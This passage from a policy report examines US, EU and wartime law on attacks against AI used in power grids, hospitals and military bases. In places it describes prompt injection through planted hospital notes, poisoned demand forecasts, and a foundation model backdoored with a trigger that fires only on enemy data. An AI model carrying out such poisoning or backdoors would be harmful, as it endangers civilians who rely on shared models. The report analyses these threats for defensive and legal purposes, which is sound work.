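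Ravi Chaudhary, a former Air Force official responsible for energy and bases, expects adversaries to attack the softest targets. Cook quotes him as saying: "It will be public works". Hardening bases makes nearby towns relatively more attractive targets, which is one reason to protect the grid too. The Atlantic Council also argues that installing advanced generation at every base would take decades and tens of billions of dollars that aren't available, so planners need to design the grid to meet defence needs as well.

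Bazilian and Matisek want the government to speed up permits in special "Defense Energy Security Zones" and use its emergency production powers to obtain scarce grid components. This route is slow too, since they report that transmission projects often take a decade and new power stations wait around five years for a connection. Most of their proposals also address a shortage of power rather than attacks, and a new line with badly protected controls gives an attacker one more target.

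Some power projects serve both military bases and civilian customers. In February 2026 an Air Force base in Oklahoma and the local utility opened a power plant for periods of peak demand, according to the U.S. Air Force's *energy resilience* news page. Another Atlantic Council article proposes that technology companies build data centres near bases and share generators on the base. This could pay for equipment the military can't afford, but the contract must specify who gets the power in a blackout. A data centre may also attract attacks, as Iran's strikes in the Gulf suggest.

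The Pentagon could reasonably give independent power first to bases that do their work on site, such as command centres. For units that have to travel, it would probably gain more from helping to protect the power supply to a few important railways and ports.

Britain's Be Ready campaign, which began on 22 October 2026, advises households to keep enough canned food, bottled water and cash for three days of disruption from a storm, power cut or other failure. The campaign costs the state little. It does not keep bases running, but families who can manage for three days make fewer demands on the emergency services, and perhaps on soldiers, while engineers restore power. Homes that can afford the supplies could have them within weeks, whereas a reactor would take longer.

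## What do the laws require of operators, suppliers, armed forces and attackers?

As of December 2026, few binding laws deal specifically with attacks on AI. Most of the rules that protect power companies and hospitals apply to AI only because it is software. The main exceptions are a US defence law, which covers AI that the Pentagon buys, and the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for critical infrastructure start in December 2027. In wartime, attackers must follow treaties that long predate modern AI, and governments disagree about how those treaties apply to data.

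| Rule | Who has to follow it | How it treats AI |
|---|---|---|
| US grid cybersecurity standards | Companies that own or run the high-voltage grid | As software |
| US medical-device law | Makers of devices that can connect to the internet | As software |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | The Pentagon and, later, its AI contractors | By name |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Mostly medium and large organisations in essential sectors | As software |
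| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk AI, from December 2027 | By name |
| December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners | Nobody, because it is voluntary | By name |

### American rules for utilities and hospitals

The Department of Energy is the lead agency for energy, the Department of Health and Human Services for health care, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. CISA leads eight sectors, including information technology. A lead agency mostly advises and coordinates. Whether anyone can fine a careless operator depends on other laws, which differ greatly between sectors.

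The grid has the strictest rules. NERC writes the grid's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, FERC approves them, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. The standards require companies to control access to important systems, record changes to them, manage risks from suppliers and prepare for incidents.

The standards focus on systems whose failure or misuse would affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. An AI model that adjusts equipment automatically could easily meet that test. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand usually would not, unless it shares a protected network with systems that do. Yet a false forecast could leave the grid short of power the next day. The standards also leave most local distribution to state regulators, so they would probably not cover a feeder like the one in Xia's experiment.

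Water companies have much lighter duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their computers and write an emergency plan, but it sets no minimum level of security. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

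Medical devices have had their own cybersecurity law since 2023. To get approval for a device that can connect to the internet, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The law applies the same requirements to AI and other software. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that discusses threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, but manufacturers do not have to follow it.

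Many of the most common hospital AI tools, including those that write notes or book appointments, are usually not medical devices. The security rule of HIPAA, the health privacy law, still requires hospitals to protect the patient records these tools use. It also requires a risk analysis but does not prescribe any test for prompt injection, so a hospital could give an agent access to thousands of records without checking whether a planted note can mislead it.

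### What the Pentagon has to do

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deals with attacks on AI more directly than any of these civilian rules.

| Section | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practices and gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Write a security framework and make AI contractors follow it | None, though a progress update was due on 16 June 2026 |
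| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models | June 2026 |
| 1533 | Complete a framework for assessing models | June 2027 |

The policy must address prompt injection, model tampering, supply-chain attacks and other threats, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The report to Congress must also cover AI software that staff use without authorisation, a dependency that ordinary assessments can miss. The section does not require the Pentagon to publish the report. The dates for the assessment team and its framework come from WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

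Section 1513 matters most to suppliers, because it will apply to any company that develops, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) covers a system's source code, weights and training data as well as the finished product. The most capable systems may need protection similar to that of national security systems. But the Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of these protections against how much they would slow AI development, and the section sets no deadline for contractors to comply.

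The AI framework is to become part of the defence purchasing rules and of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive information (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). But on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to start on 10 November (Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*), because of concern about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, 2026). Contractors' self-assessments under the first phase continue (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). A company can therefore still win many contracts with only a self-assessment of its security, and the AI requirements may have to wait until the programme has been reviewed.

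Other sections of the act are narrower. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on the Pentagon's use of AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and suppliers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The defense secretary can grant exceptions for research and some national security work. The ban covers the armed forces' use of Chinese open-weight models but does not stop a utility next to a base from using them. The act also requires an annual report on the board that coordinates mission assurance, and NSA guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage.

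A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump rejected the idea that security requires a licensing system for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner.

### European rules for AI in infrastructure

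The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and, where appropriate, protect against data poisoning and adversarial examples. Most cybersecurity laws do not mention such attacks.

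These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. According to Software Improvement Group (2026), those products include medical devices, and neither date depends on a further decision by the Commission.

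The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that buys a control model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to comply with the new rules.

The category is also small. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the draft guidelines a "narrow gateway" because an infrastructure system must meet several conditions at once to count as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The 2026 changes narrowed the term "safety component". The supplier must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and AI meant only for purposes such as convenience, automation or "performance optimisation" does not qualify.

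Some rules for AI suppliers already apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect the models and the computers that run them. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. These rules may help utilities and hospitals more in the short term than the high-risk rules, because so many products use the same few models.

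The NIS2 directive of 2022 covers cybersecurity more generally and applies, through each country's own laws, to energy companies, hospitals, cloud providers and many others. These organisations must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. When they learn of a significant incident, they must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an incident normally counts as significant only if it causes, or could cause, serious disruption, loss or damage. If a control room catches a poisoned forecast before acting on it, the regulator may never hear about it, so the public record contains few attacks on AI.

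### One forecasting tool, two customers

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that forecasts the next day's electricity demand. A utility uses it to decide how much power to buy, and an army uses it to decide when to charge the batteries on a base.

In Europe, the AI Act probably classes the utility's copy of the tool as high-risk if the supplier markets it as a way to prevent dangerous overloads. It is probably not high-risk if the supplier markets the same software as a way to buy power more cheaply, because that is performance optimisation. An attacker who corrupts the forecast could do equal damage in both cases, so the classification depends more on how the supplier describes the tool than on the danger. NIS2 requires the utility to manage the tool's cyber risks either way.

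The AI Act does not apply to AI that a company sells, or an army uses, exclusively for military purposes. NIS2 also excludes public bodies that work mainly in defence. The army's protection therefore comes from national rules and its contract with the supplier. But if the supplier markets the same product for both civilian and military use, the AI Act still applies to that product, even when the customer is an army.

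| | The utility's copy | The army's copy |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | NIS2 applies, and the AI Act's high-risk rules apply if the tool has a safety purpose | Neither applies to exclusively military use |
| United States | The grid standards may not cover a day-ahead forecast | Section 1513 will cover it once the Pentagon writes the rules |

In the United States, only the army's copy will have security rules written for AI. This is odd because American bases depend on outside electricity, so a false forecast at the utility could hurt a base more than one in the base's own battery controller. The utility may still benefit if both copies come from the same model, since the supplier would have to secure the weights and training data for its military contract.

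### Should AI become a sector of its own?

ARI wants the president to designate AI as the 17th critical infrastructure sector. The proposal covers models, AI data centres, specialised chips and the services that deliver AI to customers. It applies four tests that CISA proposed in 2021.

| Test | ARI's case | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The parts share common functions | They all help to build or run AI | Existing sectors already cover many of them |
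| Losing the sector would be debilitating | Government, defence, finance and energy all use AI | No known AI outage has had such an effect |
| Existing arrangements do not manage the risks | No agency handles poisoning or stolen weights across the whole industry | An existing lead agency could take this on |
| Coordination would help | No company can defend itself alone against a state | The government has been cutting the help it offers |

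The second test looks hardest to meet today, because most organisations that use AI could still work without it for a while. ARI's case is stronger as a forecast, because dependence on AI is growing quickly and the government could prepare for it now.

The best argument against a separate sector for AI is that other sectors already use it widely, as ARI's own evidence shows. Officials made a similar argument about space. CISA had suggested considering space systems and the bioeconomy as new sectors, but the president added neither in 2024, and officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that it made little sense alone. ARI replies that space already had regulators, whereas no authority oversees AI's risks on a comparable scale, and that AI has distinct weaknesses such as poisoned training data. These are good reasons to have some agency oversee AI's risks, but not necessarily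 to create a sector.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports a similar view from Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official. Hayden expects the most advanced models to count as critical infrastructure one day, possibly as part of an existing sector such as IT. ARI prefers CISA as the lead agency because it already works across sectors. Hayden predicts that agencies will fight over the role.

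Designation would give AI companies access to threat intelligence, security software and help with incidents, often free of charge. Recent cuts at CISA might leave them with less help than ARI hopes. In return, the companies would fall under a 2022 law that directs CISA to require reports of major incidents within 72 hours. ARI also wants a federal task force to audit AI data centres and develop enforceable security standards.

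Most of the cost would come from those standards. A large cloud company could probably meet them easily, but a small supplier might leave the market, which would make customers even more dependent on the large ones. Hospitals and utilities might also wait longer for tools that prevent faults or save staff time. The suspension of the contractor certification shows how quickly such objections can stop a programme. Designation with incident reporting alone would cost much less and would begin to fill the gap in data on attacks.

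In the Carnegie Endowment's proposals, Pendleton and colleagues focus mainly on how infrastructure operators adopt AI, and they want to apply established methods for making other risky technologies resilient. They address their recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental organisations, so much of the agenda need not wait for a presidential decision. The proposals could work alongside ARI's plan, which would do more about a compromised model developer, while Carnegie's approach suits a water company deciding whether to let any model, however secure, control its pumps.

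### Hospitals, power networks and data centres in war

Outside armed conflict, criminal law and the general rules between states mainly govern the attacker's conduct. UN members have also endorsed a voluntary norm against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure. Once an armed conflict begins, the law of armed conflict also applies, including to cyber operations connected with the fighting. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their First Additional Protocol of 1977. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

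Hospitals have the strongest protection. Armed forces must not attack them and must "respect and protect" them, which rules out interfering with their work. A hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it to harm the enemy outside its medical role, and normally only after a warning has been ignored. Treating wounded soldiers does not count as harming the enemy, so American civilian hospitals would not become lawful targets by taking in casualties from the war.

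A power network may be a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if damaging or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A substation that feeds a rail yard full of tanks could qualify, even if it also supplies a town. The attacker must then compare the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage, and cancel the attack if the harm would be excessive. An attack on the same substation would be unlawful if it supplied a hospital and the tanks had left the day before.

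In 2024 the International Criminal Court applied these rules when it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that many of the targets were civilian and that, for any that were military, the expected harm to civilians would have been clearly excessive.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. If a commander can stop the trains for a day by hacking one switch, that may be legally preferable to bombing the substation. Hacking is not always preferable, though, because malware that spreads to other networks can harm more civilians than a well-aimed bomb.

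A commercial data centre becomes a possible target if armed forces use it for military work. Hosting targeting software would probably be enough, but a company's general reputation as a military supplier would not. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify what is in the building. Iran's strikes in the Gulf may have breached this duty if RUSI's analysts are right that Iran probably did not know what was in the data centres. Even when the military use is certain, the attacker must weigh the harm to bank customers and hospitals that rely on the same building against the military advantage.

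The protocol also requires defending governments, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from civilians. Separate data centres for military work would serve this purpose and make it harder for an enemy to justify striking commercial ones.

### Is corrupting data an attack?

Many of these limits apply only to "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence. Corrupting an AI model causes no physical damage by itself, so governments disagree about when it counts as an attack.

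Israel counts a cyber operation as an attack only if it could be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage, directly or indirectly. France counts an operation as an attack if the target stops providing its service, even temporarily. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also counts operations that disable a computer or network. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), by a group of international legal experts, takes an intermediate position. Most of the group thought that loss of function counts if the repair requires new physical parts.

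| Invented case | Narrow view | Broad view |
|---|---|---|
| A false forecast causes a blackout that the attacker expects to kill people | Attack | Attack |
| Corrupted data stops a port's scheduling software until staff reload it | Not an attack | Attack |
| A poisoned model makes forecasts slightly less accurate | Not an attack | Probably not, because the service continues |

States and experts also disagree about whether data can be a "civilian object", which armed forces must not attack. Israel and most of the Tallinn experts think it cannot, because an object in the ordinary sense is tangible. France thinks the law protects civilian content data, such as bank and medical records. A trained model is a file of numbers, so the same question applies to it.

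The argument for protecting data is that losing it can hurt people more than losing a building. If an attacker erased a country's pension records, millions of people might go without money even though nothing physical was damaged. But a ban on altering any civilian data could outlaw minor operations that states have long considered lawful, such as defacing a propaganda website. It might also lead a commander to bomb a port, if hacking its software became as hard to justify as destroying its cranes. A rule protecting only essential data, such as medical and pension records, would avoid most of these problems, and the ICRC particularly emphasizes such data.

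Even in military operations that are not attacks, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians and must respect hospitals. The Tallinn experts extended the duty to respect hospitals to include data that hospitals need for their work. Planting false notes in a hospital's AI assistant would therefore be unlawful under almost any interpretation of the law.

Poisoning a widely used foundation model may also be unlawful because the law prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit to military targets. An army might poison a model because its enemy uses it to plan supply convoys, but nurses and grid operators in a dozen countries may rely on the same model. If the attacker expects those civilians to be physically harmed, the operation counts as an attack even on Israel's narrow view. The operation might be lawful if the poisoning took effect only in response to a trigger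 that appears only in the enemy's military data, and the attacker had good reason to believe that the trigger would never appear elsewhere.
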